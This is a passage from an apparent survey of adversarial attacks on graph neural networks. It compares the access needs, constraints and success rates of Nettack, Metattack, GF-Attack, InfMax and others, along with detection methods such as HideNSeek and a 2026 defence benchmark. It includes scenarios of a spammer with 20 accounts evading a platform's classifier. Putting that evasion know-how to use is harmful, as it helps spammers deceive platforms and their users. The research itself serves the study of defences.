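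The survey's definition of "black-box" is not consistent either. In one passage, black-box attackers can query for "output scores or labels", but in a later one they cannot get predicted probabilities. GRABNEL and TIRBA both need probabilities, so they are black-box only by the first definition. In describing TIRBA, Lan and Yuan use "black-box" to mean that the attacker can make only a limited number of queries.

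InfMax is much stricter and forbids any probing of the victim model. Ma, Deng and Mei note that the meaning of "black-box" varies and that researchers who attack image classifiers sometimes call a similar setting "no-box". That name would also suit GF-Attack. PEANUT uses no labels or predictions, but it needs node embeddings, which the victim model computes. It is therefore not a no-box attack, and it does not fully meet Chang's definition of restricted black-box access.

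In both versions of their paper, Chang and colleagues class RL-S2V as restricted black-box, even though it learns from the victim model's predictions, which their definition forbids. The mistake may come from the name, since Dai and colleagues had called their less strict limit a "restrict black box attack".

Chang and colleagues may instead have trained RL-S2V on a surrogate for the victim model. *Task and Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2021), "following the formulation" in the GF-Attack paper, describes training RL-S2V for 100,000 steps against a surrogate GCN and then using it to attack other models. The attacker doesn't have to query the victim model but needs labels to train the surrogate, which is more than restricted black-box access allows.

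Chang and colleagues defend their strictest level of access by arguing that labels are hard to obtain, for example in credit scoring, where users are usually anonymous. But anonymity would also hide the users' connections and features, and GF-Attack needs the entire adjacency matrix.

### Nettack and Metattack

An attacker who has labels can develop the attack on a surrogate model instead of querying the victim. Zügner and colleagues did this in 2018 with Nettack, using a surrogate in the form of a two-layer SGC with class scores $\hat A^2XW$. In the tests, the attacker trained the surrogate on the labels of 10% of the nodes and used another 10% to decide when to stop training.

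For a target node $v$ with current class $c_0$, Nettack tries to maximise

$$\max_{c\ne c_0}\,[\hat A^2XW]_{vc}-[\hat A^2XW]_{vc_0}.$$

GRABNEL's loss measures the same kind of gap, but computing it requires querying the victim model. Nettack scores every permitted edge flip and feature flip on the surrogate, makes the best one, and repeats until the budget runs out. It scores feature flips with the same calculation that GAIM later used. For edge flips, it updates the affected entries of $\hat A^2$ directly, which is much faster than multiplying the matrices again.

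In Nettack, the attacker by default knows the whole graph and all the features. Zügner and colleagues chose this assumption to study the worst case, and they report that the attack also works when the attacker sees only part of the data.

Nettack keeps the surrogate's weights fixed, even when the operator will later retrain the victim model on the altered graph. Metattack, an untargeted poisoning attack, takes the retraining into account. Zügner and Günnemann introduced it in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (2019). It treats each entry of the adjacency matrix as a number that could change slightly, and works out how the change would affect the surrogate after training. Each training step updates the parameters $\theta$ by

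$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\alpha\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{train}}(\theta_t,A),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. Since every step depends on $A$, Metattack follows the effect of an entry through all of them. The result is the meta-gradient $g_{uv}$, the rate at which the damage grows as $A_{uv}$ increases. Metattack then flips the edge with the highest score

$$g_{uv}\,(1-2A_{uv}),$$

and starts again. The factor in brackets is 1 for an absent edge and −1 for a present one, so a positive gradient favours adding an edge and a negative one favours deleting it.

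Metattack can also estimate the damage at unlabelled nodes by using the surrogate's own predictions as labels. Following every training step takes a lot of time and memory, so the paper also tests shortcuts, such as adding up the ordinary gradients from each step.

Neither Nettack nor Metattack queries the victim model. Jin and colleagues classify both as gray-box attacks. Chang and colleagues classify Nettack as a practical white-box attack, but in one passage they describe Metattack as working in a black-box setting.

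### An attack based on nearby labels

*Efficient, Direct, and Restricted Black-Box Graph Evasion Attacks* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2020) introduced an evasion attack that needs neither the victim's parameters nor a surrogate model. It relies on label propagation, an older way to classify nodes that has no learned weights. Each labelled node starts with a 1 for its own class. In every round, each node replaces its values with a weighted sum of its own and its neighbours' values, as a GCN does with features. After $K$ rounds, an unlabelled node gets the class with the highest value.

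Let $I(v,u)$ be the effect of node $u$'s starting value on node $v$'s final value. It depends only on the paths between the two nodes and the degrees along them. To move a target $v$ from class $c_0$ to class $c$, the attack maximises

$$\sum_{u:\,y_u=c} I(v,u)\;-\sum_{u:\,y_u=c_0} I(v,u).$$

It does this by connecting $v$ to nodes of class $c$ or cutting its edges to nodes of class $c_0$, one flip at a time.

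In a GCN, the contribution of node $u$ is $I(v,u)$ times a factor that depends on the model's weights and on $u$'s features. Dropping this factor from the final formula, as the derivation does, implicitly assumes that every node is equally typical of its class. The attack can then ignore features.

Wang and colleagues say that the attacker needs to know only the nodes within $K$ steps of the target and their labels. This slightly understates the requirement. A new edge from the target to a node $K$ steps away brings nodes that were up to $2K-1$ steps away within $K$ steps of the target, and the formula also uses their labels.

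They also call the attack restricted black-box, which doesn't fit Chang's definition because the attack always needs either labels or, if the attacker lacks them, predictions obtained by querying the victim model. The tests used even more information, because they set the wrong class $c$ to the victim model's second most likely class for the target.

With known labels and six edge flips per target, the attack made a two-layer GCN assign the chosen wrong label to 98% of targets in Cora, 96% in Citeseer and 89% in Pubmed. Six flips is a generous budget, since the average document in Cora has only four edges. Nettack had similar success rates but took 5 to 50 times as long.

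The paper gives conflicting success rates for two flips on Cora, 81% and 90%. The results listed with the 90% figure are identical to those for an SGC on another dataset, so they were probably copied by mistake.

### The requirements compared

The table shows what each attack used or assumed in its main form. For attacks on graph classification, "whole" means all of the graph under attack.

| Attack | Graph | Features | Labels or training graphs | Model type assumed | Answers from the victim model | What it changes |
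|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | Whole, but part can be enough | Yes | Labels | Similar to a GCN | None | Edges and features |
| Metattack | Whole | Yes | Labels | Similar to a GCN | None | Edges |
| RL-S2V | Whole | Yes | Other graphs or nodes to practise on | None | Predicted labels, with many queries in training | Edges |
| ReWatt | Whole | Yes | Other graphs | None | Predicted labels, with up to about 13,000 queries per training pass | Edges |
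| GRABNEL | Whole | If the graph has them | None | None | Class probabilities, with up to 40 queries per flip | Edges or new nodes |
| TIRBA | Whole | Yes | Members of one class, from labels or predictions | None | Class probabilities, number of queries not reported | One new node |
| GF-Attack | Whole | Yes, but they barely affect the choice | None | A known graph filter | None | Edges at the target |
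| GC-RWCS | Whole | Which ones matter | Labels and the victim's gradients, for the feature change | Similar to a GCN | None | Features |
| InfMax | Whole | Which ones matter | Labels, for the feature change | Similar to a GCN | None | Features |
| GAIM | Whole | Yes, with their ranges | Labels | Similar to an SGC | None | Features |
| Wang and colleagues' attack | Area around the target | No | Labels, unless it queries | GCN or SGC | None, or predicted labels | Edges at the target |
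| Blackknife | Neighbours of the targets | Those the attacker may see | Labels of the targets | For graphs with several node types | None | Edges at the target |
| PEANUT | Whole | Yes | None | None | Node embeddings | New nodes |

An attack can sometimes work on model types other than those it assumes. Wang and colleagues designed their attack for GCNs and SGCs, but with six flips it also succeeded on 63% to 80% of targets when the victim was a GAT or a JK-Net.

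InfMax also requires a guess about how easily nodes change label. In the main tests, Ma, Deng and Mei set the cap $a$ in InfMax-Unif to 0.01 for every dataset and victim model, and values between 0.005 and 0.02 gave similar results. But when the feature changes were very small, the simpler RWCS sometimes did better against a GCN. An attacker who can make only small changes should therefore assume higher thresholds for changing a node's label.

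### An attacker with 20 accounts

Suppose someone controls 20 ordinary accounts on a social network and has crawled the friend lists of a few thousand others. The platform's model labels each account as spam or ordinary, but the platform doesn't publish these labels.

InfMax and GC-RWCS are designed for a similar situation, which Ma, Ding and Mei describe as one where an attacker has a few bot accounts. The attacker with 20 accounts can change their features, and may know from experience which features suggest spam. But these methods are for selecting which nodes to alter, and in Cora 27 were selected from roughly 2,400 permitted nodes. An attacker who is willing to alter all 20 accounts doesn't need to select among them.

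If the attacker wants to alter only five of the accounts, it matters again which five it picks. The incomplete crawl then becomes a problem, because an account's influence depends on everyone within $L$ steps and on how many friends those people have. If each person has 100 friends, two steps can reach about 10,000 people and four steps about 100 million. The InfMax experiments used four steps, so this attacker would have to use a rougher estimate of influence.

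Nettack can also restrict its changes to accounts that the attacker controls. In one set of tests, the attacker controlled five neighbours of the target but not the target itself. To use Nettack here, the attacker would still need labels, but might collect some by noting which accounts the platform suspends. With labels for the area around one of the 20 accounts, the attacker could also use Wang and colleagues' attack to choose new friends for that account.

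Blackknife needs even less of the graph, only the immediate neighbours of its targets. But it trains a surrogate model on the labels of a batch of targets. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the attack when the attacker can observe only a few targets, so twenty accounts may not be enough.

GF-Attack computes eigenvectors for the whole graph, but the attacker has only the crawled part. They could run it on that part, though Chang and colleagues' experiments don't show how well that would work. Opening a new account for TIRBA would be easy, but the attacker can't see the class probabilities that guide the attack. The attacker can't use PEANUT either, because the platform doesn't reveal its embeddings.

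### An attacker who can submit whole graphs

Now suppose a website classifies discussion threads. Anyone can upload a thread as a graph, and the site returns a single label.

ReWatt and RL-S2V can both work with this if the attacker has other threads to practise on. ReWatt doesn't need true labels for those threads, because it only checks whether the prediction has changed.

The number of queries may be a bigger obstacle. ReWatt needs practice threads, and 5,000 queries might not be enough for one pass through as many as it trained on in the larger Reddit dataset. The label-only attack by Mu and colleagues needs no practice threads, but if it used as many queries per graph as it did on COIL, 5,000 would be enough for about three threads.

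GRABNEL needs only the thread under attack, but it can't learn from labels alone. Every unsuccessful flip would return the same label, so its regression couldn't distinguish promising flips from useless ones. If the site also returned probabilities, GRABNEL would be a good choice for attacking a few threads. Nettack, GF-Attack, InfMax and GAIM are designed to cause errors on nodes within one graph, so the attacker would have to adapt them first.

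The attacker must also be able to make the changes in the real thread. Moving someone else's reply on the forum requires control of that person's account or of the forum itself, whereas anyone can upload a copy of the thread with the reply moved.

### Fewer queries, more data

Attacks that make no queries usually need more data instead, such as the entire graph for GF-Attack or labels for InfMax's feature change.

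Wang and colleagues ran their attack once with true labels and once with labels obtained from the victim model, and the success rates differed by less than two percentage points. Most of the victim model's predictions matched the true labels. A platform that publicly marks accounts as spam may therefore give attackers nearly everything they need to train a surrogate, even if it keeps its training labels secret.

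Data can also be more useful to an attacker than queries. With six flips per target on Cora, Wang and colleagues' attack succeeded on 98% of targets, while the query-based bandit attack by Wang, Li and Zhou succeeded on 80%, even with unlimited queries.

A few queries could still help an attacker who relies mainly on data. Ma, Deng and Mei suggest using them to estimate the thresholds in InfMax, which should take far fewer queries than training a reinforcement-learning attack. They did not test the idea.

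## How tightly the changes can be constrained

An attacker may know which change would do the most harm but be unable to make or hide it. Researchers represent these limits as constraints on the altered graph. Bahi cautions that many attacks assume the attacker can rewrite arbitrary edges, which may not be true of a real attacker.

### The kinds of constraint

The simplest constraint limits the total number of edge changes. This stops the attacker from rewriting the whole graph, but not from replacing all the edges of many nodes. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, point out that a 5% budget on Cora-ML allows 798 changes, although most nodes there have fewer than three edges. (The figure seems to count every edge twice, but 399 changes would still be enough to replace all the edges of many nodes.) They therefore also limit the changes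 at each node, usually to half its degree, rounded down, so the edges of a document with a single citation cannot be changed.

Other constraints limit which nodes the attacker may change. Zügner and colleagues specify a set of attacker nodes. Only these nodes' features may be changed, and every edge added or removed must have at least one end in the set. In a social network, this prevents the attacker from editing strangers' profiles or the friendships between them. It still allows an attacker's account to befriend anyone, although many networks require the other person to accept. InfMax's cap on degree also restricts which nodes the attacker may change.

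Preserving degrees rules out changes that turn an ordinary account into a hub or strip it of its friends. Blackknife preserves only the target node's degree. Even preserving every node's degree still allows large changes. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) note in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* that an attacker can rewire an entire graph by repeatedly swapping the ends of two edges, without changing the degree distribution.

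Preserving the Laplacian eigenvalues (the spectrum) rules out some of these swaps. Suppose six accounts form a ring, 1–2–3–4–5–6–1. Replacing edges 3–4 and 6–1 with 3–1 and 4–6 splits the ring into two triangles. Every account still has two friends, but the algebraic connectivity falls from 1 to 0. ReWatt's rewirings tend to change the eigenvalues little, though the attack doesn't limit how much they change. Such a limit would restrict GF-Attack more than ReWatt, because GF-Attack looks for flips that shift the eigenvalues of the graph filter.

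If two accounts swap all their friends, the graph keeps the same shape, with the two accounts in each other's places. Its eigenvalues and degree distribution do not change, but a GCN now mixes each account's features with those of the other's former friends. A defender could detect the swap only from the features or from a record of the earlier friendships.

The last kind of constraint preserves the true label, so that a changed prediction must be a mistake. This is easy when a formula gives the label, as in Dai and colleagues' task of counting a graph's connected components, but no such formula exists for identifying spam accounts or the subjects of papers. *Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) applies the constraint to models that count small patterns, such as rings of four nodes. One version fixes only the number of patterns, so a change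 can destroy one if it creates another. A stricter version preserves the patterns themselves.

### Three budgets side by side

The table compares typical budgets for the three main attacks. The ReWatt column assumes a graph with 1,000 edges and a budget of 3%.

| | ReWatt | GF-Attack | InfMax on Cora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Change one graph's label | Change one node's label | Lower accuracy across the network |
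| Budget | 30 rewirings | 1 edge flip | 27 nodes, 28 features each |
| Edge changes | 60 | 1 | 0 |
| Feature entries changed | 0 | 0 | 756 |
| Nodes whose degree changes | Up to 60 | 2 | 0 |

These budgets have no common unit. Nettack's formula, which adds edge and feature changes together, would give totals of 60, 1 and 7,560, the last because InfMax changes each feature by 10. The formula counts one new friendship the same as a change of 1 in one feature, and there is no reason to think the two would affect a GNN equally or matter equally to a defender.

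GF-Attack's budget of one flip applies to each target separately, whereas InfMax has to mislead as many nodes as it can with one set of changes.

Percentages are little help in judging how noticeable these changes are. One edge is about 0.02% of the edges in Cora, but it doubles the degree of a document with one citation. Changing 756 entries also alters about 0.02% of Cora's feature matrix, but 28 new words are more than an average document contains. A defender who tracked degrees would miss InfMax's attack, but checking for impossible feature values would detect it immediately.

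### Nettack's test on the degrees

Zügner and colleagues argue that a budget alone may not keep an attack unnoticeable, so Nettack also has to pass a statistical test. In many real networks, the share of nodes with degree $d$ is roughly proportional to $d^{-\alpha}$, a pattern known as a power law. The test asks whether the degrees before and after the attack could come from the same power law. It estimates the exponent from the $n$ nodes with at least $d_{\min}$ edges:

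$$\alpha \approx 1 + n\left[\sum_i \log\frac{d_i}{d_{\min}-\tfrac12}\right]^{-1}.$$

It does this for the original graph, for the altered graph, and for both sets of degrees pooled together. If $\ell$ is the log-likelihood, which measures how well a fitted power law explains the degrees, the test statistic is

$$\Lambda = 2\left[\ell_{\text{original}}+\ell_{\text{altered}}-\ell_{\text{pooled}}\right].$$

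Nettack may flip an edge only if the likelihood-ratio statistic $\Lambda$ stays below 0.004. $\Lambda$ compares power-law fits to the degree distributions of the original and modified graphs, and it is close to zero when a single exponent fits both graphs about as well as two separate ones.

A conventional test at the 5% level would flag a graph only if $\Lambda$ exceeded 3.84. Zügner and colleagues chose a much lower limit because they expect a suspicious defender to prefer false alarms to missed attacks. Two independent samples from the same power law would fail their test 95% of the time. An altered graph passes more easily because it is a copy of the original with a few edits, so $\Lambda$ starts at exactly zero.

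If an attack changes $m$, the average of the logarithms in the formula, by $\delta$, then $\Lambda\approx\frac n2(\delta/m)^2$. With 1,000 nodes, the attack reaches the test's limit when $m$ has changed by 0.28%, whereas $m$ would typically differ by about 4.5% between two independent samples. If $m$ is 1, the limit allows about four new edges between nodes that have three edges each. However, an attacker who swaps the ends of edges can make any number of changes and keep $\Lambda$ at zero.

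Nettack has a separate rule for features. It can always remove a word from a document, but it may add one only if that word already appears elsewhere alongside enough of the document's other words. Words that occur with almost everything count for less. Without this rule, the attack on papers about neural networks favoured words such as "david", which no paper in that class contained. With the rule, it chose words such as "probabilistic", which 25 papers in the class contained.

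*Community detection robustness of graph neural networks* (2025) still uses the degree test for both Nettack and Metattack. *Structack* (2021), an attack that links poorly connected nodes with few neighbours in common, adds a check on clustering coefficients. A node's clustering coefficient is the share of pairs of its neighbours that are joined by an edge.

### How attackers get around the tests

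Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) showed in *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks* that attackers can easily get past such tests. They examined Nettack's likelihood-ratio test and three Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on Cora. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests, which look for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, compared degrees, clustering coefficients and homophily (here, how similar a node's features are to those of its neighbours).

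Their attacker used PGD to find four times as many harmful edges as the budget allowed. It then chose from these, one at a time, the edges that kept the noticeability score lowest. With budgets of 4% to 20% of the edges, this reduced the scores by 64% to 100%, and by at least 97% for three of the four measures. The attack became at most two percentage points less effective, and for two of the measures it did more damage. Presumably a strong attack finds many edges that do similar harm, so the attacker can be selective.

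The tests also miss small attacks. When the attacker chose edges to evade a particular measure, that measure's score stayed near zero until the added edges amounted to between 5% and 12% of the original number. None of the four measures reached significance at the 5% level until the attacker had added more than 10% of the original number, which is over 500 false citations in Cora.

This is because each test compares distributions over the whole graph. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on Cora's 2,708 nodes is significant only if the two distributions differ by about 0.037 at some point. For degrees, this means about 100 more nodes must have risen above some degree than have fallen below it. Each new edge raises the degrees of only two nodes, and the attacker can spread these increases over nodes with different degrees.

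The finding on significance is less damaging to Nettack's own rule, which limits the likelihood-ratio score to 0.004, about a thousandth of the cutoff that Jo and colleagues used for significance at the 5% level. But the selective attacker would probably evade that rule too, since it reduced the score almost to zero.

### How HideNSeek scores each edge

Jo and colleagues propose a measure called HideNSeek, which examines individual edges instead of overall statistics. Its core is a learned edge scorer, LEO, that estimates how likely each edge is to belong to the original graph. LEO combines three scores for every pair of nodes:

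- A GNN computes the first from the features and edges of the attacked graph.
- Another GNN computes the second on a new graph, which it builds from inferred relationships between nodes.
- The third is a direct measure of how close the two nodes are, such as the similarity of their features.

LEO also learns how much weight to give each score for each pair.

LEO trains on the attacked graph without labels showing which edges are false. It treats the existing edges as genuine and an equal number of random unconnected pairs as false. Because the attacker added some of the existing edges, LEO leaves out the lowest-scoring existing edges in every round of training.

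HideNSeek then computes the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen original edge gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means LEO separates the two groups perfectly. Jo and colleagues compared LEO with eleven other ways of scoring edges, using five attacks on six datasets with a 10% budget. LEO was best in 23 of the 28 cases that could be run. The table shows AUROC for three of the datasets. The DICE attack adds edges between classes and deletes edges within them.

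| Attack | Cora, best other | Cora, LEO | Citeseer, best other | Citeseer, LEO | Chameleon, best other | Chameleon, LEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.824 | 0.894 | 0.893 | 0.926 | 0.970 | 0.973 |
| DICE | 0.834 | 0.899 | 0.896 | 0.942 | 0.944 | 0.960 |
| PGD | 0.809 | 0.874 | 0.882 | 0.931 | 0.943 | 0.880 |
| Structack | 0.880 | 0.941 | 0.886 | 0.950 | 0.968 | 0.968 |
| Metattack | 0.840 | 0.894 | 0.886 | 0.893 | 0.958 | 0.963 |

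On Citeseer, cosine similarity between two documents' words was the second-best method for every attack. A defender can therefore get most of the best method's performance by checking whether papers that cite each other share any vocabulary. This check fails on Chameleon, a network of Wikipedia pages in which linked pages often belong to different classes. Cosine similarity scored below 0.6 there for all five attacks, and a simple model based on node degrees beat LEO against PGD.

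HideNSeek was also harder to evade. Jo and colleagues measured how far a selective attacker could lower each noticeability score without losing effectiveness. Depending on the dataset, the attacker could lower the next-best measure's score by 1.4 to 6.8 times as much as HideNSeek's. HideNSeek also gave substantial scores when the attacker had added only 2% of the edges. Comparing these scores with those of the older measures somewhat favours HideNSeek, because a useless edge scorer would still get 0.5, while the older measures start at zero.

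Even a detector with a high AUROC can flag far more genuine edges than false ones. Suppose an attacker adds 106 edges to Cora, an increase of 2%. With an AUROC of about 0.9, a cut-off that catches 80% of them might also flag 15% of the genuine edges. The defender would then have to sort about 85 false citations from nearly 800 real ones. Deleting suspicious edges without checking them can still help. GNNs trained on the remaining graph were up to 12.4% more accurate than those trained after using the next-best filter.

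Jo and colleagues built a similar scorer for features and tested it on RWCS, the forerunner of InfMax. On Cora, its AUROC rose from 0.769 to 0.940 as the attack rate went from 4% to 16%, while Nettack's word rule scored 0.522 to 0.626. One likely reason is that the word rule is based only on which words are present, so it misses values that are far too large. Jo and colleagues say that continuous changes to features that should be 0 or 1 make an attack blatant.

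### How much one edge can do

Two attacks with the same number of edges can differ greatly in strength. Fang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks*, give each possible new edge a "noise" value, which measures how much harm it should do and not how visible it is. For a target $u$ and a new neighbour $v$, it is

$$\mathrm{LN}(u,v)=\frac{\mathrm{DIS}(u,v)}{\sqrt{(n_u+1)(n_v+1)}},$$

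where $n_u$ and $n_v$ count each node's neighbours and the node itself. The dissimilarity $\mathrm{DIS}$ is the cross-entropy between the class probabilities that a surrogate GCN gives to the two nodes. The denominator comes from the GCN's own weights. If two candidates are equally dissimilar to the target, one with a single neighbour has about twice the noise of one with eleven.

Fang and colleagues allowed as many new edges as the target already had. Adding the noisiest edges misled a GCN on 74.7% of targets in Cora. Shortlisting edges by noise and then choosing among them with the surrogate raised this to 93.6%, and searching for good combinations raised it to 96.8%. Nettack reached 90.4%.

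In Cora, the shortlist method chose neighbours with an average degree of 1.66, compared with 4.08 overall, and none of them belonged to the target's class. Such edges should be among the easiest for a defender to spot by comparing features, though Fang and colleagues did not test this. They describe their budget as a way to keep the attack unnoticeable, but it lets the attacker double the target's degree.

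### When the change alters the right answer

If an attacker replaces most of a node's neighbours, the node may no longer be recognisable as a member of its old class. Gosch and colleagues argue that a model that changes its prediction in such a case has not made a mistake.

To measure how often this happens, they generated two-class graphs from a known recipe, so that the best possible prediction can be calculated. Two nodes are connected with probability 0.63% if they share a class and 0.15% if they don't, which gives nodes about as many edges as in Cora. Each neighbour in a class therefore multiplies the odds of that class by about 4.2. Leaving features aside, a node with three neighbours in class A and one in class B belongs to A with odds of about 18 to 1. Two new neighbours in B make the odds even, and a third makes B the better answer.

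The table shows the share of nodes for which connecting the node to members of the other class changed the best answer.

| New edges at the node | Weak features | Strong features | Very strong features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 25.7% | 6.2% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 46.8% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
| 4 | 66.6% | 25.7% | 3.4% |
| The node's degree | 55.4% | 21.9% | 3.2% |
| The node's degree plus 2 | 99.4% | 51.7% | 9.1% |
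| *Best accuracy from features alone* | *68.4%* | *92.6%* | *99.3%* |

The second-to-last row uses the budget that Zügner and colleagues gave Nettack in their main tests. The figures show what such a budget permits, not what changes Nettack made. Gosch and colleagues also found many changes that misled GNNs without altering the best answer, so genuine attacks exist within the same budgets.

The objection may apply to some attacks even with a budget of one edge. GF-Attack caused a GCN to misclassify between 5.9% and 9.5% of the Cora documents it had classified correctly, which is close to the 9.1% of nodes in the first row. The two graphs are too different for a direct comparison, but in some of GF-Attack's successes the altered graph may really indicate another class.

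A model can also fail in the opposite way, by keeping its old prediction after the best answer has changed. Gosch and colleagues call this over-robustness. In one setting with weak features, it made up 30.3% of a GCN's apparent robustness. Adding label propagation, which also uses the neighbours' known labels, reduced that share to 20.9%.

How serious the objection is depends on what a label means. In these artificial graphs, the right answer is whatever class the data make most likely. But a spammer who befriends ten ordinary users is still a spammer, and a genetics paper is still about genetics after someone adds false citations. For the platform, the wrong label is still a harmful error. The objection does show that the model isn't to blame, since no other classifier could have done better with the same altered data. Such an attack is evidence that the data are easy to falsify, not that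 GNNs have a particular weakness.

Researchers have since tried to design attacks that address this objection. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AHSG*, agree that limits on edge counts and degrees are not enough, and give an example in which swapping the ends of edges changes how two nodes should be classified while every degree stays the same. Their attack trains a surrogate GNN and treats its internal values for each node as the node's meaning. It then blends the values of nodes in the same class, which should keep what the class has in common, and searches for edge flips that reproduce the blend. The weakness of this approach is that it relies on a GNN to define meaning, when the reliability of GNNs is itself in doubt. Jo and colleagues note that the original method is hard to extend to real graphs, where nobody knows the best possible classifier.

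### What tighter constraints cost the attacker

*Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* provides a fairly direct comparison of attacks with and without a per-node limit. Gosch and colleagues ran two closely related white-box evasion attacks with the same total budget, a percentage of the edges at the target nodes. Only one of them also limited the changes at each node to half that node's degree. The table gives a GCN's accuracy.

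| Dataset | No attack | 10%, total limit only | 10%, with per-node limits | 25%, total limit only | 25%, with per-node limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 72.0% | 51.7% | 54.7% | 38.0% | 45.3% |
| Cora | 79.9% | 59.1% | 60.8% | 44.1% | 47.9% |
| Cora-ML | 82.5% | 57.4% | 59.2% | 38.0% | 48.5% |
| Pubmed | 77.4% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 39.3% | 52.8% |

With the 25% budget, the per-node limits reduced the damage by between 11% and 35%. The limits are stricter than they first appear because a new edge counts against the limits of both its ends. The attacker therefore can't use nodes with a single edge even as false neighbours, although Fang and colleagues' formula suggests that these are often the most harmful. The only exception was an artificial graph in which most edges join different classes, where the attack with per-node limits did slightly better at 25%, but by less than the margin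 of error.

Limits on distance and on well-connected nodes, such as ReWatt's two-step rule and GC-RWCS's cap on degree, also weaken attacks moderately. Preventing the attacker from editing the target directly weakens them far more. Zügner and colleagues allowed Nettack a number of changes equal to the target's degree plus two, and retrained a GCN on each altered graph. On Cora-ML, the GCN classified 90% of the targets correctly before the attack and 1% after Nettack had edited the targets themselves. When Nettack could edit only five of each target's neighbours, the GCN still classified 67% correctly. Adding random edges from the target to nodes of other classes reduced accuracy to 61%, slightly lower than Nettack achieved by editing neighbours.

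## How the attacks fare against defences and stricter tests

Published success rates for these attacks are hard to compare. ReWatt's rates count graphs whose predicted label changes, GF-Attack's come from a separately altered graph for each target, and InfMax's come from a single altered network. Results for the same attack can also differ widely between studies, as they did for GC-RWCS on Cora.

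Ngo and colleagues found that the original tests of six popular attacks on node classification used different data splits, victim models and targets. Several omitted the tuning that an operator would normally do before deploying a model. The designers of one attack, PR-BCD, did not compare it with Nettack, even on small graphs.

### The 2026 benchmark

In May 2026, Ngo and colleagues published a benchmark that runs the attacks under the same conditions. It took 453,461 training runs, most of them to find good settings for the victim and surrogate models. The attacker could flip one to five edges per target.

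All six attacks use a surrogate model trained on known labels:

- Nettack makes the best-scoring flip, then looks for the next.
- FGA flips the edge with the largest gradient.
- PGD treats edges as fractions while it searches, then converts them back to whole edges.
- PR-BCD does the same for random blocks of edges, which makes it usable on large graphs.
- SGA searches only the area around the target.
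- GOttack considers only nodes in certain structural positions.

The benchmark's naive baseline, L¹D-RND, uses no surrogate model. It chooses between adding and deleting an edge with equal probability. To add one, it connects the target to the best-connected node in a random sample. To delete one, it favours neighbours whose surroundings have large feature values.

The choice of targets strongly affects how successful an attack appears. Researchers have usually followed Nettack in attacking ten nodes that the model classifies confidently, ten that it barely gets right and 20 random ones. Ngo and colleagues added the ten nodes with the most edges and the ten with the fewest, and kept only ten random ones. This lowered misclassification rates by an average of 9.8 percentage points, and by 26.9 in one test on Pubmed. Three of the strongest attacks caused undefended models to misclassify an average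 of 88% of Cora documents with one citation, but only 6% of those with 14.

Tuning the victim model changed the rates by an average of 5.2 points, sometimes up and sometimes down. On Cora and Citeseer, SGA did about 15 points more damage to a tuned GIN than to one with fixed settings.

With two to five flips, Nettack was the best attack in 36 of 48 evasion tests on the citation networks. It did badly on Chameleon and Squirrel, two networks of Wikipedia pages. With one flip, it misled a GCN on 1.9% of targets in Squirrel, compared with 69.9% for PR-BCD. On a citation network of 169,343 papers, only SGA, PR-BCD and the naive baseline finished within the 120-hour limit.

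### What this means for ReWatt, GF-Attack and InfMax

The benchmark does not include ReWatt, GF-Attack or InfMax, so its results bear on them only indirectly.

It is doubtful that GF-Attack's scoring adds much to a random flip at the target. L¹D-RND, one of the simplest attacks, needs only the graph and its features, so an attacker with restricted black-box access could use it. With one flip, it caused errors on 13.2% of a GCN's targets in Cora, and a fully random version did equally well. The corresponding figure for GF-Attack was 5.9% to 9.5%, though with a different mix of targets.

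GF-Attack and InfMax probably also affect mainly nodes with few edges. When Ngo and colleagues changed the attacks to alter features instead of edges, the average success rate was 94.9% on the least connected targets and 11.9% on the most connected.

ReWatt attacks graph classification, which the benchmark does not cover. But ReWatt beat RL-S2V by at most 4.9 points on the Reddit data with matched budgets, which is less than the average effect of tuning. Tuning the victim model differently could therefore change which attack performs better.

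### The defences in the benchmark

Ngo and colleagues also tested nine defences. The table shows the average misclassification rate over all seven attacks, including the baseline, for evasion with one flip per target. A dash marks a missing result.

| Model | Method | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed | Squirrel | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | No defence | 26.7% | 25.4% | 30.6% | 38.9% | 36.9% |
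| GCN-Jaccard | Deletes edges between dissimilar nodes | 20.8% | 19.6% | 28.5% | – | – |
| GARNET | Rebuilds the graph from its main spectral components | 18.9% | 20.0% | 16.0% | 13.0% | 13.7% |
| GNNGuard | Down-weights edges between dissimilar nodes | 7.4% | 3.9% | 3.8% | 31.4% | 0.0% |
| RUNG | Down-weights edges with large feature differences | 18.6% | 18.6% | – | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| ElasticGNN | Tolerates sharp differences between some neighbours | 22.5% | 21.3% | 22.2% | 15.6% | 13.0% |
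| RobustGCN | Gives uncertain nodes less weight | 26.8% | 22.0% | 31.4% | 26.3% | 25.0% |
| GRAND | Trains on randomly thinned data | 16.3% | 20.5% | 20.4% | 4.4% | 2.3% |
| GCORN | Constrains the weight matrices | 22.3% | 19.5% | – | 18.1% | 15.3% |
| NoisyGNN | Adds noise inside the model | 23.7% | 27.0% | 16.1% | 57.4% | 45.9% |

The RobustGCN defence did no better than an undefended GCN on Cora or Pubmed, and NoisyGNN did much worse on Squirrel. GNNGuard's perfect score on Chameleon is misleading because GNNGuard deleted every edge, which left an edge attack nothing to exploit. The misclassification rate covers only targets that the model classified correctly before the attack, so it does not reflect any accuracy lost by ignoring the edges.

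The naive baseline was surprisingly strong against defended models, and was the best attack in 26 of 30 tests against GRAND. Ngo and colleagues suggest that defences guard against carefully optimised changes but miss cruder ones.

### Cleaning the graph

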